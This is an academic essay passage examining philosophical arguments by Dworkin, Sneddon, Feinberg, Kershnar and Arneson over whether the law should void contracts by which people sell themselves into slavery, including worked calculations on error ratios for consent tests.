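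Dworkin sees no reason for rational people to accept an absolute ban on suicide. He thinks they would accept an enforced waiting period, like the one for couples who file for divorce. He also imagines a "Suicide Board" consisting of a psychologist and a member chosen by the applicant. The board would have to meet and talk with the applicant, but he would not need its approval. If no such arrangement proved practical, Dworkin says, there might have to be no restriction at all.

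A slavery board on the same model would talk to the seller and perhaps make him wait several months. If he still wanted to sell himself, the courts would enforce the contract. This might help the grieving man, if waiting periods change people's minds, but it would do nothing about the debtor's poverty. It also wouldn't support Mill's rule, under which the contract is void however often the seller comes back.

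Dworkin's treatment of suicide is hard to reconcile with his principle about future freedom. Death ends all of a person's future choices, so the principle seems to justify an absolute ban on suicide too. Dworkin could reply that a slave may spend decades wanting a freedom that the law denies him, while a dead man wants nothing. But then the argument depends on what the slave will later want or suffer, not only on how much freedom he has lost.

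Dworkin's remaining category is dangers that people do not understand or properly appreciate, which he illustrates with smoking. One smoker does not know the risks, and Dworkin thinks he needs information. Another knows them and wants to quit but lacks the willpower, so coercion would help him achieve his own goal. A third knows the facts but gives them too little weight because the illness is far off. The seller most likely to resemble this third smoker thinks mostly about the money he will receive tomorrow and hardly at all about his twentieth year as a slave.

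In that situation, the state would have to show that the seller would reject the contract if he weighed the facts accurately, and it could not assume this just because slavery is bad. Dworkin accepts that people are entitled to take some very great risks with their lives, as mountaineers do. He also gives weight to the part an activity plays in someone's life. A ban on climbing, for instance, could take away something central to a climber's idea of who she is.

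To prevent abuse of these powers, Dworkin places a heavy burden of proof on the authorities. They must show exactly what harm they want to prevent and how likely it is. He adapts a maxim about criminal trials, saying it is better that two men ruin themselves than that one be unjustly deprived of liberty.

Taken literally, Dworkin's maxim implies a threshold for a rule based on doubtful consent. Suppose that a proportion *p* of sellers choose involuntarily and would be ruined, and that the others choose soundly. A law that voids every contract rescues the first group and wrongly restricts the second. If one wrongful restriction is as bad as two ruined lives, the law does more good than harm only when *p* is greater than 2(1 − *p*), which means that more than two-thirds of sellers choose involuntarily. Dworkin does not propose this calculation, but it shows how much the state might have to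 prove. His principle about future freedom does not require this evidence, because everyone who becomes a slave loses that freedom.

Dworkin also says that society must use the least restrictive means of achieving its purpose, even if this is expensive or inconvenient. This favours treating slavery contracts as void over punishing the people who make them. But if the purpose is to protect sellers whose judgement is impaired, a state that could reliably identify them would have to screen each seller's consent and enforce the contracts of those who passed. Screening would not achieve the purpose of preserving every seller's future freedom. For that purpose, the state might make a runaway servant repay some of the money he received, but it could not send him back.

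Green (2010), in *Dworkin on paternalism*, reads the essay as depending on hypothetical consent and objects that Dworkin does little to explain why other paternalism is wrong. The two halves of the essay can lead to different rules for slavery contracts. The future-freedom principle would void all of them, while some of Dworkin's insurance policies would only delay them. Dworkin connects the two halves by saying that people would most readily accept paternalism that preserves their ability to consider and carry out their own decisions. A rational person might therefore insure against slavery to protect his future freedom. But he would still give up his right to make one voluntary choice, and the rule would still be hard paternalism.

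### Dworkin's second thoughts

In "Paternalism: Some Second Thoughts" (1983), Dworkin thought his earlier definition too narrow for paternalism outside the law, since a doctor who lies to a dying patient acts paternalistically without using force. Even within the law, he noted, the state can influence people without coercion, for example by refusing to enforce contracts. Alemany García explains that Dworkin came to see paternalism as a violation of autonomy, in which someone takes over another person's decision or interferes with how that person reaches it.

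According to Alemany García, Dworkin also admitted that he had not made clear whether his 1971 argument always assumed some defect in the person's competence. His reasons had included features of the person, such as irrationality and ignorance, and features of the decision, such as danger and irreversibility. He now distinguished soft from hard paternalism and looked for cases in which interference seemed justified even though there was no good reason to presume that people were acting involuntarily. These cases included slavery contracts, safety rules, and collective measures such as fluoridating the water supply.

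Dworkin then looked for ways to defend the slavery rule without accepting hard paternalism. He suggested that different principles might apply when a court refuses to enforce a contract, because the refusal may frustrate what people want but does not directly interfere with their actions. He also appealed to the interests of third parties, since few people would want to live in a society that had to hunt down runaway slaves and return them to their owners.

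Dworkin withdrew the argument that, to protect people's autonomy, the law should stop them from becoming slaves. He used "autonomy" to mean a capacity to reflect critically on what kind of person one wants to be and to take responsibility for it. Many philosophers instead use the word for the right to decide matters that are one's own, as distinct from freedom, the range of options one has. Dworkin saw nothing incoherent in a person deciding, after reflection, to live under another's orders and identifying with that life. If such a person is autonomous, protecting autonomy cannot justify forbidding his choice. The objection would have to rest on some idea of how people ought to live.

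Dworkin still hoped to avoid that conclusion. People who sell themselves usually want something else, such as money, so he suggested treating the sale as a miscalculation about how to get it. He concluded that hard paternalism might never be needed. But this does not cover a seller who has calculated correctly, or one who wants to be a slave for its own sake. Alemany García rightly calls Dworkin's position undecided. In the same paper, Dworkin defends making sailors carry life jackets because this greatly reduces their risk while barely limiting their liberty.

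Dworkin's entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the view that paternalism can be justified when restricting a person's autonomy in the short run advances it in the long run. He gives the example of drugs that destroy the mind, and calls this justification "essentially Mill's argument" against slavery contracts. He presents it as one possible view, alongside the view that paternalism is justified when it does more good than harm and the view that it is justified when everyone would agree to it. The comparison with drugs works better if autonomy is a right to decide, which the slave gives up, than if it is a capacity for reflection, which the drugs destroy but slavery need not.

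### Sneddon's objection

In *What's Wrong with Selling Yourself into Slavery?*, Sneddon (2001) argues that Dworkin was wrong to treat freedom as the value at stake. He thinks freedom matters because it helps people to be autonomous, and he distinguishes two kinds of autonomy. A person shows shallow autonomy when she acts on a desire that she wants to have, as when she wants coffee and is content to want it. Deep autonomy is self-rule, which involves considering whether one's desires are worth having and what values should shape one's life.

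Autonomy in making particular choices can conflict with deep autonomy, which is directing one's own life. A patient who lets a doctor make all her medical decisions so that she can stay healthy for other projects gives up some choices but still directs her life. A man who sells himself into slavery makes one choice that gives up his right to direct his life at all. Sneddon thinks the law should protect deep autonomy in such conflicts.

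Sneddon prefers self-rule to freedom as the central value, and an example helps show why. Suppose a penniless labourer sells himself to a rich and indulgent master, who lets him travel, study and choose his own work. He may have more options than before, so if freedom is simply a range of options, the sale may have increased it. But his master can take these options away at any time, and the slave has no right to object. Dworkin can reply that such options are too insecure to count for much, but that reply relies on the slave's lack of authority over his own life, which is Sneddon's point.

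Sneddon also argues that slavery is unjust because it treats equals unequally. Master and slave both have the mental capacities that entitle people to rule themselves. He says a person's moral status can change only if some non-moral fact it depends on also changes. The seller has the same brain and capacities after signing as before, so he cannot give up his right to self-rule merely by wanting to.

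This argument proves less than Sneddon claims. Signing a contract is a non-moral fact, and it often changes people's rights. A boxer feels pain as much as anyone else, but by entering the ring he gives his opponent permission to hit him. Sneddon's account requires equal treatment only when no other fact makes a moral difference, so he has to show why consent to slavery cannot make such a difference. He answers that the right to self-rule depends on a person's capacities and not on whether he wants it. But the right not to be hit also seems to depend on a person's capacities, and people can waive it.

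Sneddon concludes that Dworkin's principle "has to be given up", although he thinks its spirit survives. He would still support helmet laws and fluoride in the water, because good health keeps open the ways of life that people may want to choose. His view is no closer to soft paternalism than Dworkin's, since he accepts that the seller may choose autonomously in the shallow sense and would void the contract anyway.

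### How much the principle would permit

If the law may stop people from making voluntary choices whenever this leaves them with more freedom later, it could interfere with many choices besides slavery. It could forbid a woman to take lifelong religious vows, or a student to leave school at the legal age for a job with few prospects. It could also stop a mountaineer from climbing, since a fatal fall would end all her future choices. In 1989 the bioethicist Richard Doerflinger used the slavery example to argue against assisted suicide, because death destroys freedom altogether. Sneddon rejects the comparison because a slave loses the right to self-rule but keeps the capacities on which that right depends, which suicide destroys.

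Dworkin can partly avoid these conclusions. He says that paternalism is justified *only* to preserve a wider range of freedom, which could mean that preserving freedom is necessary but not always sufficient to justify it. His burden of proof and his demand for the least restrictive means would also rule out many laws. The law could leave a nun free to abandon her lifelong vows without forbidding her to take them, and requiring safety equipment would restrict a climber less than banning the climb.

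These limits do not explain why the mountaineer may take a serious risk of dying. A ban might preserve more freedom for her than it removed, and no equipment makes a dangerous mountain safe. Dworkin would leave her alone because climbing may be central to her life. That is a good reason, but it depends on what she wants now as well as on how many choices she will have later. The father who sells himself to save his daughter can say the same of his choice. Dworkin can reply that the father would certainly lose his freedom for ever, while the climber will probably come home. But the father knows this and still thinks his daughter's life is worth more.

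## Joel Feinberg's argument from doubtful consent

Joel Feinberg thinks that a competent adult has the right to give up his future freedom, so he cannot accept Dworkin's reason for refusing to enforce a slavery contract. He defends the refusal by arguing that courts could not reliably tell which sellers had really consented. His argument relies on the theory of voluntary choice he presented in *Legal Paternalism* (1971) and revised in *Harm to Self* (1986).

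Feinberg thinks Mill's slavery passage is most naturally read as an appeal to the seller's own long-run good, with freedom as one part of that good, and he calls it paternalistic in spirit. On this reading, the passage fits badly with the rest of *On Liberty*, where Mill describes each person as sovereign over himself. Feinberg thinks Mill should have opposed hard paternalism without exception and looked for reasons consistent with the seller's right to decide for rejecting slavery contracts. He suggests doubtful consent as one such reason, but does not claim that Mill gives it in the passage.

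### Choices that are not the person's own

Feinberg's early essay tries to reconcile two reactions to paternalism. He finds it repugnant for a state to treat adults as children, and warns that adults treated this way will lose the power to judge for themselves. But he also thinks that some laws that look paternalistic are reasonable. *Hard Cases for the Harm Principle*, a chapter that reprints part of the essay, gives two examples. The law does not accept a victim's consent as a defense for killing him, and it lets anyone use reasonable force to stop a man from mutilating himself.

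Feinberg asks whether the choice is truly the person's own. Suppose a normally calm man takes a hard drug, goes into a frenzy and seizes a butcher's knife to cut his own throat. Bystanders may hold him down, because the wish to die comes from the drug. In *Harm to Self*, Feinberg says that a non-voluntary choice is "no less foreign to him" than someone else's choice, so stopping it does not overrule the man's own judgement. The bystanders would wrong him by holding him down if he had decided to end his life while calm and fully informed.

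Feinberg doubts that this principle deserves to be called paternalism and keeps the name "soft paternalism" only because other philosophers use it. He thinks it never justifies punishing a person for endangering himself, but can justify milder measures, such as restraining someone temporarily or treating a contract as invalid.

Soft paternalism and the harm principle often lead to the same conclusion about a contract, because a contract involves a second person. Feinberg imagines a man who agrees to a dangerous proposal while drunk and ill-informed. Anyone who carried out the proposal would wrong him, since he has not really consented, so the harm principle allows the state to step in. If he agrees again the next morning, sober and aware of the facts, the state has no reason under either principle to keep interfering. The same would be true of a man who signed a slavery contract while drunk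 and confirmed it when sober, if his second decision was voluntary enough for such a serious step.

In *Joel Feinberg and the Justification of Hard Paternalism*, Arneson doubts that non-voluntary choices are as foreign to people as Feinberg claims. In his example, a man who decides on impulse to race his car along a foggy road may be acting in character, and may like being someone who acts this way. Arneson also criticises Feinberg's comparison between a person's authority over his life and a country's sovereignty over its territory. Nobody thinks a sovereign country's neighbours may send in troops to correct an economic policy based on delusions. If people are sovereign in the same sense, they should be free to make badly informed choices too.

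Feinberg can accept much of what Arneson says about the driver, because he agrees that people who prefer a spontaneous life can act voluntarily without deliberating. He could answer the point about countries by noting that each country has procedures that settle what counts as its decision. If someone forged the result of a parliamentary vote, other governments would not have to treat it as the nation's choice. A signature given in delirium is like the forged vote, but a sane seller who has his facts wrong is more like a government with a foolish policy, and in the seller's case the comparison supports Arneson.

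### What makes a choice less than voluntary

Feinberg treats voluntariness as a matter of degree. At the bottom of his scale, a man thrown across a room by an explosion has not chosen to move, and a cook who puts arsenic on her eggs, thinking it is salt, has not chosen to poison herself. At the top are perfectly voluntary choices, which *Harm to Self* describes by listing everything that can make a choice less than perfectly voluntary. Applied to slavery, the list covers a seller who is deluded, threatened by a creditor or acting on a hypnotist's suggestion. It also covers a seller who misunderstands what the contract will do to him, or whose judgement is temporarily distorted by exhaustion, rage, drink, pain or a deadline.

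Almost every choice has at least one of these defects, and Feinberg does not think the law should demand choices without any. A man in pain from a headache can still take an aspirin voluntarily. Nor does a false belief about the outcome always make a choice non-voluntary, since otherwise everyone who lost a bet would have placed it non-voluntarily.

In 1971 Feinberg had set a higher standard, modelled on what Aristotle called deliberate choice, which requires time, information, a clear head and well-developed powers of reasoning. He later accepted that few choices meet this standard, so a state that applied it could interfere almost as often as a hard paternalist would. Aristotle's broader category of voluntary acts is too lenient for Feinberg's purposes because it includes the acts of small children, drunkards and a man who obeys a tyrant to save his family.

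Feinberg also distinguishes voluntary choices from reasonable ones. He thinks it is unreasonable to drive without a seat belt to avoid a little inconvenience, but accepts that many people in full command of their faculties choose to do so. He applies this distinction to three versions of a conversation in *Hard Cases for the Harm Principle*, in which a patient asks a doctor for a drug and the doctor refuses because it will harm him.

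In one version, the patient insists that the drug is harmless. The state may back the doctor, because the patient is not choosing to be harmed. In another, the patient says that he wants to be harmed. Feinberg thinks this is so odd that officials may presume something is wrong with the patient, but they must let him have the drug if he convinces an impartial panel that his choice is voluntary. In the last version, the patient knows the drug is likely to harm him and thinks the pleasure is worth it. Feinberg holds that the state may not overrule him if this reflects a settled view of how to live. A man who sells himself because he wants to be a slave resembles the patient who wants to be harmed, while one who sells himself for a large sum resembles the patient who wants the pleasure.

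Arneson objected that Feinberg's early essay seemed to make every act based on a mistake non-voluntary. Feinberg replies in *Harm to Self* by distinguishing mistakes of fact from a person's mistakes about his own values. If a seller believes the contract lasts ten years when it lasts for life, he has not chosen lifelong slavery. If he understands the terms but misjudges how much his freedom matters to him, the mistake is his own and he has a right to make it.

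A seller may also know the terms but fail to grasp what slavery will be like. Feinberg discusses a similar problem with heroin. A user may know that the drug is addictive without fully appreciating the danger, and Feinberg thinks this knowledge may not be enough for such a serious choice. He suggests that the user might talk to advanced addicts. If the user still wants the drug once he fully appreciates the danger, his choice is voluntary. A court could similarly require a man to meet former slaves before selling himself, or to spend a trial year under his future master's orders. The trial would not show him what it is like to be unable to leave, but Feinberg does not require people to experience an outcome before choosing it.

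### Why the standard rises with the stakes

Feinberg replaces his 1971 standard with the question of whether a choice is voluntary enough for the circumstances. The more serious and more likely the harm, the more voluntary the choice must be. If a man is about to spread cherry jam on his toast, thinking it is strawberry, a friend may tell him but may not take the jar. If he is about to pour arsenic on his eggs, the friend should stop him and find out whether he knows what he is doing.

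Feinberg also requires a choice to be more voluntary when the harm is irreversible, because nobody can correct a mistake about whether the person really chose it. He therefore sets a high standard for decisions to die. But he would set a lower one for an old patient in terrible pain from an incurable illness than for a depressed young person, since death may harm the patient much less.

Feinberg's argument can look like hard paternalism, since the severity of the harm affects whether the state may interfere. He answers that he aims to prevent people from suffering harm they have not truly chosen, and that it is reasonable to take more care when a mistake would be worse. He does not raise the standard for consent on the ground that a person's goal is not worth the risk, because that would count the state's values against the person's choice.

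He does allow officials to ask whether the person knows of a safer way to reach the same goal. If the father who wants to sell himself to pay for his daughter's operation doesn't know that a hospital would treat her for free, his choice is not voluntary enough until someone tells him. Once he knows, a soft paternalist may not refuse him just because slavery seems too great a sacrifice.

Arneson argues that this theory makes too much depend on a small difference. Suppose two men sign identical contracts, and one man's choice barely meets the standard while the other's falls just short. Under soft paternalism, the first would be bound for life and the second would go free, though their decisions were almost equally voluntary and slavery would be just as bad for both. Arneson thinks voluntary choice is important, but not enough to justify such different outcomes. Feinberg could reply that any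 legal test creates borderline cases, as an age limit does, but an age limit seldom decides whether someone loses every right for the rest of his life.

### What a person can give up

Feinberg thinks that increasing a person's freedom can violate his autonomy, or right to decide. If someone drags a man out of a police state and into a liberal democracy against his will, the man gains freedom, but his captor has violated his autonomy. Feinberg concludes that a person may trade freedom for something he values more, and that others may not prevent the trade for his own good.

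In *Harm to Self* Feinberg goes further and argues that a person can give up autonomy itself. He imagines that the Canadian parliament, following its own constitution, votes unanimously to make Canada the fifty-first American state. If the Soviet Union blocked the merger by threatening to invade, Canada could complain that its sovereignty had been violated, even though the threat kept it independent. Similarly, Feinberg thinks that if a man voluntarily chooses to stop governing himself, anyone who prevents him violates his autonomy at the time of the choice.

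This commits Feinberg to a harsh position on slaves who change their minds. When a person's earlier and later decisions are equally voluntary and the earlier one was meant to be irrevocable, Feinberg's theory inclines him to favor the earlier one. A slave who had truly consented could not claim release merely because he now wanted to leave.

Feinberg does hold that a slave cannot give up his duties to other people or his responsibility for what he does. Suppose a master orders his slave to murder a stranger. The slave's duty not to kill corresponds to the stranger's right not to be killed, and the slave cannot sign away a right that belongs to someone else. If he commits the murder, he also cannot excuse himself by saying he was only an instrument of his master's will.

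Citing the sociologist Orlando Patterson, Frederick (2014) notes in *Voluntary Slavery* that every society that had slavery held slaves responsible for their crimes and punished them. He infers that slaves remain moral agents with duties to others, even though the law lets their owners treat them as property. These duties protect strangers and restrict what a master may order. They do not void the contract, since a man could sell himself to a master who never told him to harm anyone.

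### Willing volunteers

To show that a voluntary sale is possible, Feinberg asks why a sane person might want to make one. Some people might find slavery attractive in itself because they want to atone for a sin, achieve humility or devote themselves completely to another person. Feinberg would check such motives carefully, but he thinks it dogmatic to assume that none of them could lead to a voluntary sale. Some seem to him no crazier than a hermit's motives for going to live in the desert.

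Feinberg thinks people of this kind would hardly need a legal contract. They could obey a master without one, and enforcement would make a difference only if they later wanted to stop. They could still make a solemn promise to stay, as unmarried lovers might vow lifelong fidelity. If the slave left, the master would lose only a benefit he had received for free.

Frederick describes someone who thinks lifelong service would be the most worthwhile life for him, but who knows he is lazy and will leave when the work becomes hard. A promise would not be enough to keep him there, so he wants other people to hold him to his decision, like an addict who asks a clinic to ignore his pleas for drugs. The example shows that by refusing to enforce the contract, a court can defeat the purpose of someone who seeks slavery for its own sake.

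Other volunteers would become slaves for the money. Feinberg imagines a benevolent man who agrees to become a slave for ten million dollars, which he gives to medical research or to a sickly widow's children. The buyer must pay in advance, because once the man has no rights, his master could break a promise to pay later with impunity. Frederick adds that the man must spend the money or give it away before his slavery begins, because otherwise his master could order him to hand it back.

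In *Harm to Self*, Feinberg says that this volunteer is not neurotic or obsessed with guilt, and that his values are not even eccentric. The volunteer takes a serious risk for a good cause, and Feinberg asks whether this is any stranger than risking one's life to climb a mountain. The buyer does need the contract, because he loses both his money and the slave if the slave runs away.

The benevolent volunteer matters because the usual doubts about consent do not apply to him. Because of him, Feinberg also questions Arneson's suggestion that slavery contracts are suspect because the parties bargain from unequal positions. If the law refuses this man, it refuses someone whom, under Feinberg's own theory, it has no right to stop for his own good.

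### From doubt to a conclusive presumption

Feinberg nonetheless thinks the state might be justified in refusing every slavery contract. Because the seller gives up all his rights for ever, his choice must meet a higher standard of voluntariness than any other agreement requires, except perhaps a suicide pact or a request for euthanasia. Courts would also have strong reason to suspect that any seller had not chosen voluntarily, so they would have to examine each case thoroughly.

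That would be slow and expensive, and taxpayers might have to pay for psychiatrists and hearings. But Feinberg gives little weight to the cost. He expects very few people to apply, and the state could make the buyer pay for the tests.

The greater difficulty is that even expensive tests would sometimes give the wrong result. Feinberg fears, for example, that officials would approve some mentally ill people, who would then become slaves. Since the evidence is unreliable and there is already a strong general presumption that such choices are not voluntary, he suggests that the least risky course might be to make that presumption conclusive. Courts would then treat every seller's consent as involuntary, whatever evidence he offered.

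A conclusive presumption is hard to reconcile with what Feinberg says about such presumptions elsewhere. If a policeman sees a man about to chop off his own hand, Feinberg thinks the policeman may stop him, because people who do this have rarely chosen it voluntarily. But he says this presumption should always be "rebuttable in principle". In 1971 he said the man would have to prove his case before a tribunal, though he admitted that this might be too much to ask. By 1986 he thought it would hardly respect the man's autonomy to make him prove that he was calm and competent, and wanted the tribunal to look into the facts itself. A man who wants to sell himself gets no such hearing if the presumption against him is conclusive.

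One way to reconcile the two positions is to say that the tribunal decides about one man, while the slavery rule has to cover everyone who might apply. Even if some sellers do consent, the law might conclusively presume that none do because officials would make too many serious mistakes if they tried to find out who did. But a tribunal that lets people cut off their hands would also make irreversible mistakes, so Feinberg needs to show that mistakes about slavery would be worse or more common.

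The conclusive presumption also changes whom the rule protects. A court turns away the benevolent volunteer because it might fail to recognise other people who have not really consented. The rule is not hard paternalism towards him, because the court does not claim to know his good better than he does. To protect strangers, it stops him from doing something he has a right to do.

Feinberg uses similar reasoning about a law that makes people wear red clothing in the woods during hunting season. According to Arneson, Feinberg argues that some people would otherwise go out in drab clothes without thinking of the danger, and that the law may protect them even though it also restricts people who would knowingly take the risk. Arneson replies that he would still support the law if everyone knew the danger and no one else were made worse off. He concludes that its real justification is preventing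 harm to the people who take the risk. Likewise, if courts had a perfect test of consent, anyone who would still refuse the volunteer would need a reason other than doubtful consent.

### One hundred refusals and one enslavement

Feinberg supports the conclusive presumption by proposing that it is better for the state to wrongly refuse permission to, say, one hundred people than to wrongly permit the enslavement of one. He adds that if the law allowed voluntary slavery at all, a good many people would probably be enslaved without their real consent, even under the strictest tests.

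Whether the ratio supports a complete ban depends on who would apply and how well officials can test whether a choice is voluntary. Suppose, using invented figures, that 1,000 people apply to sell themselves, and that the officials' test passes 95% of those who choose voluntarily and 5% of those who do not. If the state uses the test, some people become slaves without real consent. If it bans all slavery contracts, it avoids those mistakes but refuses every volunteer the test would have passed. On Feinberg's ratio, the ban is better only if there are fewer than one hundred of these volunteers for each person the test would wrongly pass.

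| Applicants who choose voluntarily | Volunteers the test would pass | People the test would wrongly pass | Wrongful refusals that would be equally bad | Better policy on Feinberg's ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 855 | 5 | 500 | Testing |
| 50% | 475 | 25 | 2,500 | Ban |

When 90% of applicants choose voluntarily, a ban would wrongly refuse 855 people who would pass the test, in order to save 5 from wrongful enslavement. Those 5 count for as much as 500 wrongful refusals, so testing is better. When only half choose voluntarily, a ban would wrongly refuse 475 people who would pass, in order to save 25. Those 25 count for as much as 2,500 wrongful refusals, so the ban is better. With this test, the two policies are about equally good when 84% of applicants choose voluntarily.

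A more accurate test would strengthen the case for testing, though perhaps less than one might expect. Suppose that half the applicants choose voluntarily and that the test wrongly passes only 1% of the others. It would pass 475 volunteers and 5 people who had not really consented. The ban would still be slightly better, because passing those 5 counts for as much as refusing all 500 volunteers, and the test also refuses 25 volunteers.

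Feinberg's argument for a ban therefore depends on how many sellers would choose voluntarily and how often tests of consent would be wrong, but he gives no estimate of the first and no measured rates for the second. The proportion of voluntary sellers would also depend on social conditions. In a famine, most applicants might be desperate, while in a rich country with good welfare provision, a larger share might be people like the benevolent volunteer. A ban that was justified in the society facing famine might not be justified in the rich one.

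The ratio is also a moral judgement, and Feinberg offers the figure of one hundred only as an example. If one wrongful enslavement were as bad as ten wrongful refusals, the original test would be better than a ban even when half the applicants had not chosen voluntarily, since the ban would save 25 people by wrongly refusing 475. Dworkin's maxim about paternalism in general treats an unjust loss of liberty as worse than self-inflicted ruin, the reverse of Feinberg's weighting, so anyone who applied it to slavery would favour testing by a wide margin.

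Feinberg has good reason to treat wrongful enslavement as much worse than wrongful refusal. A person the state wrongly allows to become a slave may spend decades under someone else's command, whereas one it wrongly refuses keeps his rights and can still work for the buyer. But a refusal can also do serious harm. If the benevolent volunteer's ten million dollars would have paid for research that saved lives, people might die because the state refused him.

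Feinberg's later work on euthanasia makes a fixed ratio harder to defend. Opponents of legal euthanasia often argue that even if some patients have a right to die, legalization would lead to mistakes and abuses. In *Overlooking the Merits of the Individual Case* (1991), Feinberg answers that they wrongly assume that mistakenly letting someone die is always worse than mistakenly keeping someone alive. He argues that neither mistake is always more serious in itself. Slavery differs because refusing to let people sell themselves does not usually condemn anyone to months of pain. But a father who needs the money to save his daughter's life could also ask the court to consider what its refusal would do in his case.

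### Kershnar's case for permitting the contract

In *A liberal argument for slavery* (2003), the philosopher Stephen Kershnar argues that a liberal state should permit slavery contracts. He claims that a person can waive both his right not to be enslaved and his right not to provide someone else with a benefit. If the person waives both voluntarily, Kershnar says, the contract violates nobody's rights. He also thinks critics have not clearly shown that such contracts are wrongfully exploitative. Since liberals generally presume that people may make the contracts they want, he concludes that they should permit slavery contracts.

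Kershnar denies that consent to slavery must be involuntary or irrational. This does not refute Feinberg, who agrees that a fully voluntary sale is possible and asks whether officials could recognise one. Kershnar also says that bad consequences alone are not enough for a liberal to forbid these contracts. Feinberg can reply that if officials mistakenly approve the sale of a man who did not consent voluntarily, the man has not validly waived his right, and enforcing the contract violates it. Kershnar therefore has to take this danger seriously on his own theory.

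Kershnar could answer that courts sometimes enforce ordinary contracts by mistake, and nobody proposes to abolish contracts for that reason. But a court that wrongly enforces the sale of a house can later return the house or award compensation, whereas it cannot give back twenty years of a slave's life. The comparison would be closer if courts regularly reviewed a slave's consent and freed him when they found a mistake, though this would not help someone already enslaved for years before they found it.

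Kershnar considers the case of a criminal who agrees to become a slave if the state or his victim's representative gives up its claim to punish him harshly. Frederick says that Kershnar and Walter Block defend slavery contracts by arguing that slavery can be the lesser evil, as it may be for a prisoner facing execution or a parent whose family needs food or medical treatment. The people in these examples have strong reasons to agree, but they also act under severe pressure.

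In *Harm to Self*, Feinberg discusses this kind of pressure using the example of a prisoner who has served nine years of a fifty-year sentence. The state offers to cut the sentence to ten years if he spends a year as a subject in a dangerous medical experiment. His agreement looks coerced when compared with a free man's choices, because the alternative is decades in a prison he hates. If we take his imprisonment as given, he may still choose voluntarily, provided that nobody threatens or deceives him. Feinberg says the right comparison depends on why someone is asking whether the choice is voluntary.

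Feinberg thinks judges normally decide whether a document is legally valid by comparing the signer's situation with ordinary circumstances. That is why a will signed at gunpoint is invalid even if signing it was the best choice available. On this approach, a condemned man's contract to become a slave to avoid execution would probably be invalid too. But if a court refused to enforce it, he could still face execution, so the refusal would protect him from pressure only by taking away the option he preferred.

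Frederick would enforce slavery contracts for a fixed term but not for life. He argues that people have to discover by trial and error what kind of life will fulfil them, and a lifelong contract would prevent them from correcting a mistake. His worry concerns the seller's judgement, whereas Feinberg's ratio concerns the mistakes officials make. But a fixed term would also weaken Feinberg's case for a ban, because wrongly enslaving someone for two years is less serious than doing so for life. The contract could still do permanent damage, because in the full form of slavery that Frederick describes, the owner may legally kill the slave before the term ends.

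## Arneson's objection that both readings abandon Mill's principle

Dworkin and Feinberg both defend Mill's rule about slavery contracts with principles that permit more interference than Mill's own. In "Mill versus Paternalism" (1980), the American philosopher Richard Arneson defended Mill's absolute ban on paternalism against these alternatives. He called Dworkin's principle a rejection of the ban and Feinberg's "a very severe hedging" of it. He argued that the ban, on its best interpretation, could answer its recent critics and was more appealing than either alternative.

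### What contradicts the ban

Arneson treated Dworkin's and Feinberg's principles as substitutes for Mill's, not as misreadings of it, and asked how far each departs from it. Dworkin's principle, as Arneson summarizes it, would let the state overrule a person's free choice in order to make him better able to lead a rationally ordered life. Leading such a life is part of a person's own good, which Mill says can never justify using power against his will.

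Feinberg's principle departs from Mill's less obviously, by protecting self-harming choices only when they are voluntary enough. Mill's ban on paternalism has no such condition. It protects adults with mature faculties, and a sane woman still has mature faculties when she is angry or mistaken about a fact. Feinberg's principle may not protect the choice she makes in that state.

Mill himself made some exceptions of this kind, such as allowing a bystander to restrain a man too excited or absorbed to reflect. Whether Feinberg's exceptions go much further than Mill's depends on how demanding Feinberg's test of voluntariness is, and Arneson thought it too demanding.

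According to Hudlin's *Antipaternalism and John Stuart Mill* (1985), Arneson also thought that the exception for slavery contracts in chapter 5 of *On Liberty* was inconsistent with the absolute prohibition of paternalism in chapter 1, and he dealt with the conflict by ignoring the exception. Arneson therefore gave up Mill's argument about slavery to keep the principle, whereas Dworkin kept the conclusion about slavery and drew from it a principle that allows more paternalism.

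Mill said that his reasons for the slavery rule apply far more widely, and he used them to argue that people should be able to withdraw from many lasting commitments. Anyone who sets the slavery passage aside must find another basis for those remarks or set them aside too. Hudlin avoids this problem by denying that the slavery rule contradicts Mill's principle. In his view, a state that declines to recognise a slavery contract does not coerce the seller, so it does not violate the principle.

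Arneson later described his 1980 position as close to "hard antipaternalism". On that view, others may not interfere with a competent adult for his own good if he chooses without coercion or duress and his choice does not wrongfully harm people who have not consented. This holds even if he is agitated, careless or badly informed. The view seems to forbid a passer-by to stop the ignorant walker from crossing Mill's bridge, but its defenders can reply that seizing him is not paternalistic, because it gives effect to his own present wish to stay alive. That reply does not apply to stopping a man who understands a slavery contract and wants to sign it.

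### How more freedom can mean less autonomy

Arneson's objection to Dworkin depends on the difference between freedom, the range of options a person has, and autonomy, his right to decide. Arneson holds that this right includes taking responsibility for the results, and that a law can increase a person's freedom while reducing his autonomy.

In his later essay on Feinberg, Arneson describes young people who take up smoking because it suits their image of themselves. They know that older people tend to care more about health and to regret having started. A ban would probably leave these smokers healthier at sixty, with more years ahead and more things they could do. But legislators would have made a decision that belonged to the young people, including how much their later years should count. Their thanking the legislators at sixty would make no difference, because an opponent of paternalism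 looks at how voluntary the choice was when they made it.

In 1980 Arneson found the same distinction in Mill's toleration of Mormon polygamy, which Mill disapproved of as a violation of the principle of liberty. Arneson concluded that a Mormon wife does not live freely, but lives autonomously if she chose her life without compulsion. Her position resembles, on a smaller scale, that of a person who sells himself into slavery. If Mill could let her choice stand although it took away much of her freedom, the loss of freedom alone cannot be his reason for overruling the seller. However, Mill required that the wife be free to leave, which a slave is not.

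Feinberg accepted the distinction but questioned Arneson's description of the wife. He pointed out that a person can autonomously choose a life in which he no longer has the right to decide anything, but that it would be misleading to say he then lives autonomously. Selling oneself into slavery therefore ends the seller's autonomy as well as his freedom. Someone could revise Dworkin's principle to let the state stop the sale in order to preserve the seller's future autonomy. Sneddon proposed something similar when he put self-rule ahead of freedom.

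Feinberg's answer, that blocking a man's voluntary choice violates his autonomy now, also applies to the revised principle. Similarly, a law against selling houses would keep more owners in their homes but weaken each owner's right, because the right to a house normally includes the right to sell it. Dworkin's supporters can reply that a person who sells a house can buy another one later, while a slave has nothing left to buy himself back with. The two sides disagree over whether autonomy is a right that others must respect now or a good that the state should preserve over a lifetime.

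Arneson also argued that a policy of maximising freedom would permit far too much state interference. Cigarettes and fried food shorten people's lives, and death ends all their options, so a state that wanted to maximise people's freedom over their whole lives would have a reason to ban both. A defender of the policy might reply that some freedoms matter more to a person than others. A man who loves fried food could lose more by giving it up for decades than he would gain from three extra years of life.

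Arneson answered that this reply threatens to replace freedom with preference satisfaction, because officials would weigh each option by how much the man wants it. They could then stop him from doing anything that would leave him with more frustrated preferences in the long run. As Feinberg observed, they would be telling an adult that he may not do what he wants because he will be sorry later.

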